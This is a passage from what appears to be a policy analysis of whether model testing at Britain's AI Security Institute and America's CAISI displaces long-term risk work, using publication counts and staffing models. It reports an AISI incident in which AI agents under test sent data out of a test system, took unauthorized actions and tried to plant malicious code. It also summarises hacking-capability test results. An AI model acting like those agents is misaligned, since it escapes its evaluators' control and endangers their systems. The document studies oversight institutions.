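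Developers also have less leverage over the AI bodies than drug companies have over the FDA. In 2006, industry fees supplied 42.5 percent of the budget of the FDA's drug center, so losing them would have led to job losses. AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so their staff would keep their salaries if a developer stopped sending models.

AISI has no known equivalent of the spending restrictions that did so much to unbalance the FDA, and its founders expected it to adjust its own activities. CAISI's technology loan came closer to such a restriction, since it was for testing and related technical work. If an AISI director neglects long-term assessment, the reason is therefore more likely to be choice or pressure than a spending rule.

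AI testers cannot block a release, so if they are late, the developer can release the model without them and they lose the chance to influence the release. In that respect their deadline is stricter than the FDA's, because a company must wait for the FDA's decision even if the agency misses its goal. But without the power to block releases, AISI also has more ways to protect long-term work if its leaders want to use them. It can decline a model, run only its light tests or finish after release, whereas the FDA must eventually rule on every application.

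Carpenter and colleagues' point about visibility applies almost unchanged to AI bodies. A developer knows immediately when a test is late, but if nobody writes a threat model, the omission may go unnoticed until the harm occurs, and perhaps even afterwards.

The comparison with intelligence agencies is closer in staffing, since the same experts can often do both urgent and long-term work. The comparison also applies to managers. The WMD Commission advised that the director of national intelligence should not attend every presidential briefing, because long-term needs would suffer if current intelligence took up the director's time. AISI's senior scientists may face a similar conflict when several models arrive for testing at once.

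Intelligence briefs are daily, but each developer releases a major model at most once every month or two. AI researchers should therefore have longer uninterrupted periods than the Iraq analyst did, unless several developers' releases overlap. Pre-release tests also produce data for studying trends, whereas an analyst who spends years writing short articles may be relying on old expertise, as the Iraq analyst was by the time he stopped reading new reports.

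A small body also gives up a much larger share of its testing when it assigns people to long-term work. In 2006, ODNI's database listed 17,000 analysts across the intelligence agencies, so a long-term unit of ten would have been a negligible fraction of them. CAISI's budget would pay for at most 28 to 42 people, so a unit of the same size would take roughly a quarter to just over a third of its staff.

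The council's history also suggests that requests for advice can take an institute's time away from long-term work, even if it tests no more models than before. White House officials asked the council for so many memos because they found its advice useful. AISI's move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet brought it closer to senior officials, who may add to the requests for quick briefs that its Strategic Awareness team already handles.

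## What the government bodies have published

The fourth premise is that heavier testing makes the bodies produce less long-term assessment than they otherwise would. The bodies keep much of their work private, but what they have published gives this premise little support. AISI has published long-term studies at about the same rate since 2025, while publishing much more about how to test models. CAISI has published hardly anything except model tests and testing guidance in any year, so its public record contains no long-term work that testing could have displaced.

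### How to sort the publications

AISI lists 97 posts on its website, nearly all with a short summary. The earliest is from February 5, 2024, three months after the government set up the institute, and the latest is from October 26, 2026. Nineteen concern partnerships, grants, events, recruitment or the institute's work as a whole. The other 78 fall into six groups, according to the main question in each title and summary:

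| Group | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model tests | What can this model do now? | Test of GPT-5.5's hacking ability (2026) |
| Testing methods | How can testers measure models accurately and safely? | Release of Inspect, AISI's testing software (2024) |
| Safety research | How can people make AI safer, and how do safeguards fail? | *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* (2025) |
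| Trend reports | How fast is AI changing, and where is it heading? | *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) |
| Threat models | By what route could AI cause a particular harm? | *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* (2025) |
| Systemic-risk studies | What happens to society when many people use AI? | *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) |

A post that compares several models at a single point in time belongs with the single-model tests unless it traces how models have changed. Long-term assessment consists of trend reports, threat models and systemic-risk studies.

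Some publications could go in either of two groups. For example, RepliBench, AISI's 2025 set of self-replication tests, is based on a threat model, but AISI presents it as a benchmark, so it counts as a testing method.

Another hard case is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Most of its 21 pages concern what one Chinese model can do, but CAISI also charts the abilities of the best American and Chinese models over time. To put models on one scale even when they took different tests, staff used item response theory, a statistical method that schools also use to compare students who sat different exams. On CAISI's scale, a gain of d points changes a model's odds of solving a task like this:

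new odds = old odds × 10^(d/400)

A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. With 400 more points, its odds would be 10 to 1, and it would solve the task about 91 percent of the time. CAISI can extend the chart each time it tests a model, so each assessment can also update a trend study. The report still counts as a single-model test because its main question is what GLM-5.2 can do.

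### AISI's publications by year

| Group | 2024 (from February 5) | 2025 | 2026 (to October 26) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model tests | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Testing methods | 6 | 9 | 17 | 32 |
| Safety research | 2 | 12 | 8 | 22 |
| Trend reports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Threat models | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Systemic-risk studies | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All six groups | 14 | 28 | 36 | 78 |
| Long-term share | 21% | 21% | 14% | 18% |

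AISI has not slowed its publication of long-term posts. It published six in 2025 and five in the first ten months of 2026, which is about the same annual rate. By late October 2025, it had published only three or four, depending on when one undated post appeared.

Posts on long-term risk made up a smaller share of AISI's total in 2026 because posts on testing methods nearly doubled. If the share had stayed at its 2025 level, AISI would have published about eight posts on long-term risk instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance.

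The decline also depends on how the posts are sorted. Someone could reasonably count RepliBench as a threat model, which would raise the long-term share for 2025 to 25 percent. The same person might move four more posts into the long-term group for 2026: a study of how computing budgets affect the apparent speed of progress, a comparison of seven models in simulated network attacks, a framework for studying AI-assisted fraud, and a test of whether AI agents can rebuild biological software. The 2026 share would then also be 25 percent, so there would be no decline.

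If testing displaced anything in 2026, it was more likely safety research. AISI published 12 posts on safety research in 2025 and 8 in the first ten months of 2026, a rate of about 10 a year. Over the same period, the combined number of posts on single-model tests and testing methods rose from 10 to 23. But several of the new posts on methods are about the security of AISI's own tests, which the institute might have had to improve even if developers had released fewer models.

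These figures don't rule out the possibility that testing displaced long-term work. AISI's publications in the six groups doubled between 2024 and 2025 and kept growing in 2026, and long-term work might have grown too if tests had taken less of the institute's time. The counts are equally consistent with the institute wanting about six long-term studies a year and producing that many.

### AISI's longer-term studies and exercises

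AISI's long-term publications cover automation and persuasion as well as hacking trends. In the fall of 2025 the institute published *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, for which it interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from automating most cognitive labor. In December 2025 it published a study of how AI models persuade people, with more than 76,000 participants, according to Beaumont. The Frontier AI Trends Report followed two weeks later.

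In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study, run alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, on how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks. In the spring it analyzed 177,000 tools that people had built for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents were doing. AISI could not have answered either question by testing one unreleased model. It also published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* on May 21, 2026.

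AISI also published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring, within about two months of three of its five long-term posts for the year. The timing shows that AISI was willing to finish and publish long-term studies while developers were releasing important models. Staff may not have done both at full speed, since some of the long-term research probably dates from earlier, quieter months.

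Some of AISI's long-term work does not produce publications. In his review of 2025, Beaumont wrote that the institute had held several exercises and briefings with national security partners and other parts of government. Officials used them to plan for new AI capabilities and to practice coordinating faster in a crisis. He included them among the institute's ten main achievements.

An exercise like this needs a plausible account of what could go wrong, so AISI's staff probably had to produce threat models or something similar. Beaumont did not say how many exercises there were, what they covered or how much staff time they took, and AISI's website has no separate report on any of them. The exercises add nothing to the 2025 count, although they may have been more useful to officials than a published paper.

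### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

NIST's news list for CAISI had 21 items in early December 2026. Seven concern agreements, meetings, requests for comment and other announcements. The rest, together with two model tests missing from the list, give these totals:

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model tests | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Testing methods | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
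| Safety research | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trend reports, threat models and systemic-risk studies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most items on the list are undated, so some of the years for testing methods are estimates based on the order of the list. The two 2024 tests, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, were joint work with AISI.

All the model tests CAISI has published since then concern Chinese models. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI. In November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. According to CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

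GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished assessing it on July 8 and published the results on July 17. On CAISI's nine main benchmarks and some older tests, the model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. In hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, then about four months old. Its maker, Z.ai, had claimed that its programming ability was roughly between that of two later Claude models. But on a programming benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not released, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6.

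CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission or have to meet a release deadline. Its staff also had time to check that they had set the model up properly by reproducing some of the developer's results. Assessments like this can still take engineers away from other work, including any long-term studies.

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still published the GLM-5.2 assessment five weeks later. It also worked with AISI on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared about a week after Kimi K3's release on July 16. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. Either the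 halt did not apply to reports on Chinese models, or it did not last.

CAISI also continued to publish some results for American models. Its GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. However, the last American model with its own report on NIST's list is o1, from December 2024, so CAISI had published no such report for about 18 months before the halt.

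CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department. The article also reports that the center had earlier tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The publication date of a CAISI report may therefore depend more on the department's leaders than on how busy the center's testers are.

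CAISI's record is not much of a test of the fourth premise, because the center had no long-term publications before testing picked up and has had none since, so the number could not fall. NIST's task list for the center also gives it little reason to publish studies of systemic risk. The best sign of long-term interest in its published work is the chart of American and Chinese models, which CAISI produced by testing models and which also appears in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation.

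### What the EU has published on systemic risk

The EU AI Office's main publication on systemic risk is the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Office, and the final version came out in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security always requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, developers have to describe how the harm could happen, test their model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

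The same month, the Commission published guidelines on which models the AI Act's rules cover. Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a practical way to choose models for closer scrutiny, but it does not show how harm would spread through society.

Both documents are instructions for developers, so neither fits well into any of the six groups. The EU has largely left threat modeling to the companies. Developers who sign the code send the Office a safety report on each covered model before they put it on the market, and much of what they send is confidential. If the Office's staff compared these reports across companies, they could learn about risks that no single developer can see, such as a weakness shared by several models.

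The Office does not appear to have published a test of a particular model, its own trend report or a study of how systemic risks are developing in Europe. This gap is weak evidence that testing crowds out long-term studies, because the Office does not routinely test models before release. Its enforcement powers are also too new to have had a visible effect on its research. For most of its existence, writing and explaining rules has probably competed with long-term studies more than testing has.

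### The pause in AISI's riskiest tests

AISI's testing was interrupted twice in 2026. If testing had been taking staff time away from long-term work, each interruption should have given them more time for that work.

The longer interruption began on July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says staff stopped all related tests within about an hour and cut off internal access to the most capable models. After finding the agents' unauthorized actions, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It was ready to resume most evaluation work around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

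In those 65 days, AISI published four posts: the incident report, a tool for stopping tests early, a test of one model, GPT-6 Astra, and the October 1 update on security. It published five more by October 26. None of the nine was a long-term study.

Long-term output therefore did not visibly rise, but it is so low to begin with that a quiet spell means little. AISI published five long-term posts in the first 208 days of the year. At that rate it would publish an average of about 1.6 in 65 days. If the posts come out independently of one another, the chance of seeing none is

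P(0) = e^(−1.56) ≈ 0.21

or about one in five, even if nothing about the institute's work had changed. Had output doubled and appeared in print immediately, the chance of no posts would have been only about 4 percent. So the pause was long enough to show a large, immediate increase, and there was none.

Research rarely appears that quickly, though. AISI took about three months to publish its February estimate of hacking trends, so a study that began during the August pause might not have appeared by late October. AISI also publishes less in summer. It published only five or six posts in the same weeks of 2025.

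The pause also created a lot of urgent work. AISI assigned several teams to improve security, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They tightened controls on internet access, built a system to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how they designed tests. The institute was also checking past tests for similar behavior and investigating why the agents had acted as they did. Staff who normally tested models may therefore have had less free time. Tests in other areas could also continue, since the pause covered only the riskiest hacking tests.

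AISI's explanation of the incident is a small example of how longer-term thinking can fall behind. Giving agents open access to the internet had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and the institute admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its staff kept using a routine that had worked before, and the security team discovered the problem only after an agent had tried to plant malicious code. AISI does not blame its workload, so the incident does not show that testing left too little time for reflection. But it is the kind of lapse one would expect from Simon and March's idea that routine drives out planning.

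### The models withheld from Britain

The White House caused the other interruption, which overlapped with the end of the pause, by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the institute regained access after 17 days, counting from Politico's first report on September 24 to the *Telegraph*'s report of the reversal on October 11.

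The start date is less clear for Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had already declined to submit its latest model to AISI by September 9. British testers may therefore have gone without its new models for a month or more. This interruption also overlapped with the security work, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

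AISI published two or three posts during the 17 days, and none was a long-term study. At the institute's earlier rate, the expected number of such posts was 0.4, so zero was the most likely result. Even if AISI had tripled its long-term output and published it all without delay, the chance of no long-term post would still have been about 29 percent.

Managers also had little reason to move testers to a long study when the interruption might be brief and models could arrive again at any moment. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was negotiating to restore access. Even after he succeeded, he said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

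Cavanaugh and Camilleri, commentators writing in a personal capacity, think that moving AISI's emphasis away from pre-release tests "would free up capacity". They offer this as a premise for their proposals, without evidence from either interruption. They also warn that AISI could overstretch its technical staff by taking on too much new work. If they are right, some of the time saved on tests could go to new projects that are no more long-term than the tests.

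AISI was soon running demanding hacking tests again. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2, AISI had published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its most difficult simulated network. Anyone who had switched to long-term research during the summer may therefore have had only a few months before testing picked up again. Any studies from those months could still appear in the winter.

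### Work that publication counts miss

Publication counts are a poor measure of how much testing the bodies do. In 2025, AISI tested more models than ever but published only one post that mainly reported results for particular models. Raconteur noted that the institute had published two detailed evaluations, although it had tested 22 anonymized models in a project with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but published at most five reports on particular models. A rise in published tests may therefore mean only that officials have become more willing to publish.

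The number of publications is also an unreliable measure of long-term work, much of which may be classified or go straight to ministers. If an institute produces ten long-term studies one year and publishes six, then produces twelve the next year and publishes five, the public count falls although the institute is doing more. Threat models may be especially hard to count, because publishing a detailed account of how to cause a disaster could help someone cause one. The two threat models AISI has published in almost three years are therefore probably an undercount.

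Outsiders also can't see private briefings unless someone mentions them later, as Beaumont did with the 2025 exercises. A brief from AISI's Strategic Awareness team may change a minister's mind without ever appearing on the institute's website. After a move closer to the prime minister, staff might write more private advice and fewer public reports. An outsider counting posts could not tell whether this had happened or testing had crowded out long-term work.

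A count also treats every document as equal. The huge persuasion study, the Frontier AI Trends Report with its 66 named contributors, and a post announcing a software tool each count as one publication. AISI said at the end of its first year that its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours to build. If long-term studies are larger than other publications on average, they could represent much more than 14 percent of the work, even though they are 14 percent of the publications. Their share of the work could also be less than 14 percent, because some of the long-term posts are short pieces about an approach or summaries of work that AISI paid others to do.

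AISI's website omits some of the institute's public work. It lists the May 2024 interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety, for which AISI provided the secretariat, but none of the later editions. Including them would add large publications on long-term risk in years when AISI was also doing a lot of testing. Academic papers by its staff may also be missing, and these could belong to any of the six groups.

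## Changed mandates, politics and secrecy as other explanations

A government can change a testing body's remit, replace its director or stop it from publishing. Any of these could leave outsiders with less long-term assessment to read, even if developers released only one model a year. The Trump administration has done all three to the American center since the start of 2025. The British government has renamed AISI and moved it closer to the prime minister, but has left most of its remit unchanged.

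### What the renamings changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He wanted the institute to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Even so, he said the institute's work "won't change".

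Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee that other programs in his department were already dealing with bias. He also wrote that the government should think about future security risks as well as current ones, including the possibility that AI models could cause harm without anyone misusing them. The renaming therefore left loss of control, a central subject of long-term assessment, within the remit.

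The letter also mentions a new instruction that probably affected the institute's workload more than the name did. Kyle had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This increased testing at a minister's request, not because developers had sped up. If AISI's output on long-term risk had dropped in 2025, the instruction would have been as plausible an explanation as the release schedule.

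Some outsiders expected the new name to narrow the institute's work. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", UKAuthority reported. AISI's publications don't support the strongest version of this worry. It published more systemic-risk studies in 2025 than in 2024, though staff may have started some of them before the renaming. The new emphasis may also have led to some long-term work, since one of AISI's two published threat models is about how criminals could use AI.

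The American renaming in June 2025 changed more. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) quotes the original plan for the US institute, which included standards for authenticating AI-generated content and places where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The new task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes none of this. The department added work on foreign AI systems, international competition and resistance to foreign regulation. Lutnick said "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long under the guise of national security.

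The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" applies only to the center's national security evaluations, and the three risks it names are examples, not a complete list. A study of international competition could look years ahead without violating that instruction. NIST still used almost the same list in November 2026, with "SI" in place of "AI", so none of the year's events changed the center's formal mandate.

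Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 change mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. On long-term assessment, these views conflict less than they seem to, because the center kept its testing and guidance, which had made up nearly all of its published work, and lost parts of its remit on which it had published little or nothing.

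A narrow remit also has supporters outside the administration. Three months before the American renaming, Brookings recommended an agency dedicated to testing the latest frontier models for "specific, realistic risks" and dismissed fears of out-of-control AI as a distraction. However few models its staff have to test, a government that agrees will fund little work on loss of control because it has chosen other priorities, rather than because testing crowds it out.

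### CAISI's leadership and the publication halt

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. In April the White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. None of these accounts suggests that his plans for the center contributed to his removal.

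The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described CAISI's new testing agreements and did not explain why, according to Transformer.

The order for CAISI to stop publishing model assessments became public on June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the original *Wall Street Journal* report. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing while the government implemented the executive order. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models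 and working with other agencies.

Some officials also believed that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal*. One of the agencies in that group, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

The halt reduced what outsiders could read, but not necessarily what CAISI's staff produced. It covered assessments of particular models. CAISI had never published a threat model or a trend report, so the order did not interrupt any such publications. However, it may have made long-term assessment harder for people outside CAISI, who need published test results to study trends.

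Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, made a similar point in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. He argued that open findings help future researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". His examples were all model tests, and he did not ask for long-term studies even though he wanted more openness.

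Within weeks, CAISI was publishing reports on Chinese models again. Its report on GLM-5.2 gave scores for named American models, but six days later UK AISI and CAISI were less specific about American models in the text of their report on Kimi K3. They wrote that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. The change may reflect caution about American models, or just the shorter format of a preliminary report.

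On July 20, the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. An official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by early November, according to ABC News.

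A lack of permanent leadership probably hurts long-term work more than it hurts testing. A test comes with a subject and a deadline, so staff can run it without much direction. A year-long study needs someone to choose the question and protect the researchers' time, and a director who expects to leave within months has little reason to start one. Temporary leadership does not always have this effect, since AISI got an interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer, and published its Frontier AI Trends Report three months later.

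### Closer ties to the White House

On November 8, the Associated Press reported, in a story published by ABC News, that the White House had changed how the center works. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

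More money would pay for more staff, which CAISI badly needs for both testing and long-term assessment. But officials who pay attention to a small center may also ask it for quick answers, as they did with the National Intelligence Council. Political pressure might also affect long-term studies more than tests, because a forecast depends on judgments that an official can dispute, whereas other testers can often repeat a test.

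The same story's claim that the center has stopped publishing its research is too broad. In October the center issued guidance on AI incidents with two other agencies, according to the NSA (2026). On November 24 it published a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much more people can do with AI than without it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. It is not tied to any one release, but it is not long-term assessment either, because it is about how to run tests.

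Britain made a similar move openly in July 2026, when it transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's use of AI moved there too, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, and the prime minister created an AI Taskforce in his own office. AISI's stated mission at the Cabinet Office is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include long-term work. It is too early to tell whether either body's new position has affected its research.

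Trump has meanwhile commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News. The report seems closer to long-term assessment than most of CAISI's tasks. If the administration prefers to get such advice from the council, CAISI may produce few long-term assessments even in a year when it runs few tests.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

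The administration's most forceful actions on frontier models in 2026 show how little influence CAISI had. In June, Lutnick imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. Conner dates the order to June 12 and the models' return to July 1. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department but, according to Transformer, had only a peripheral role in the decision. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline.

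Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* gives Lutnick a larger role and reports that Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. In both accounts, Fall contributed mainly by holding technical meetings.

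Transformer reports that CAISI again had only a minor role when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The magazine also reports that officials expected CAISI to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards they were drafting, so its influence may have grown since.

If crowding out were the main problem, officials would probably rely on CAISI's tests but get too little long-term advice from it. In these cases they seem to have made little use of the tests, and neither account mentions a threat model or trend study from CAISI. This looks more like a general lack of influence. But news reports don't show everything officials read, and some of CAISI's work may have reached them through other agencies.

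The episode also weakens the idea that CAISI's managers might favor testing because it gives them influence over releases. They can't expect a quick test to give them much say if senior officials decide without it. They may still put tests first to keep developers' cooperation, or because testing is on their task list.

### Britain and the United States compared

AISI and CAISI face much the same release calendar. Both tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both bodies together. But AISI published 14 posts on long-term risks between February 2024 and October 2026, while CAISI published no long-term studies. Pressure from the release calendar cannot explain this difference if it affects both bodies equally.

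A simple formula makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose a body's long-term output is

L = a − cD

where D is demand for pre-release tests and c is the amount of long-term work that each extra unit of demand displaces. Everything else that affects output, such as the body's remit, budget and leadership, goes into a. If D is the same in both countries, the gap between them is

L(UK) − L(US) = [a(UK) − a(US)] − [c(UK) − c(US)] × D

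If extra tests displace the same amount of work in both bodies, the last term is zero. The whole gap then comes from a.

AISI published three long-term posts in 2024 and the American institute published none. That was before the American institute was renamed CAISI, and before the list of "demonstrable risks", the publication halt and the changes of director. These events cannot have created the gap, though they may have kept CAISI from catching up.

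Differences in budget and original remit are more plausible explanations. AISI has a much larger budget, and its founding mission was forward-looking, while the American institute began with standards, guidance and evaluations. However, the evidence from 2024 is thin because there are only three posts and the American institute was still getting started.

The EU AI Office also fits this explanation, since it does little testing but has no known long-term studies of its own. Having little testing to do is evidently not enough for a body to produce such studies when it has other duties and few staff.

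The comparison cannot detect a loss that both bodies share. Suppose that in a year with few tests AISI would produce ten long-term studies and CAISI four, counting confidential ones. If heavy testing reduced each body's output by four studies, AISI would produce six and CAISI none. The gap would still be six, even though testing had displaced eight studies in total. The comparison can therefore help explain why AISI publishes more than CAISI, but it cannot show whether AISI would publish more if developers slowed down.

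The release calendar could also contribute to the gap itself if a small body has less slack. AISI has far more staff than CAISI, but testing a given model thoroughly takes about the same number of people in either country. In this invented example, a body of 100 people and a body of 30 each want to keep ten people on long-term work, and both put tests first:

| Year | People needed for tests | Long-term staff in the body of 100 | Long-term staff in the body of 30 |
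|---|---|---|---|
| Few releases | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Many releases | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The larger body can take the extra testers from other work, such as building software or managing grants, but the smaller one has to use all its staff. In the formula, c is zero for the larger body and two-thirds for the smaller one, where 15 extra testers displace ten people from long-term work. The two bodies have the same releases and priorities, but faster releases end long-term assessment only in the smaller one.

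CAISI's published record matches the second row of this example but not the first. It published no long-term studies even in 2024, when it had agreements with only two developers and published two model tests. It may have been too new to have any studies ready, or it may have kept them confidential.

The larger budget the White House has requested for CAISI could help distinguish these explanations. If the center received the money, had staff to spare and still produced no long-term assessments, even confidential ones, its mandate and leadership would be much more likely causes than the pace of releases.

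## How much a shortage of long-term assessment would matter

The fifth premise is that losing long-term assessment would matter. That depends on the kind of study. Independent researchers track AI trends about as well as AISI does, but they cannot replace work that uses secret information, and most have no duty to advise ministers on what to do.

Government bodies have good reasons to put tests first. Before a release, the developer can still fix what testers find, as Anthropic did when it changed its defenses in response to government researchers' findings. Tests also give officials facts they would otherwise have to take on trust. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, found that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Developers also largely design the safety tests themselves.

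### What the test of Claude Mythos Preview found

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find weaknesses in their own software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the hacking ability of a version of the model.

The first set of tests was AISI's series of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. On the harder ones, the model had five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

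These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

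The model did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. In the tests, AISI staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model was also still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

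The tested version was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partners received this newer version on April 7. A pre-release test can therefore be accurate and still understate what the released model can do.

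### What officials did with the results

Ministers used the findings within eight days of the announcement. On April 15, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, wrote in an open letter to business leaders that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at hacking than any earlier model it had assessed (*AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked companies to discuss the threat at board level, get a government certificate for basic security and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre.

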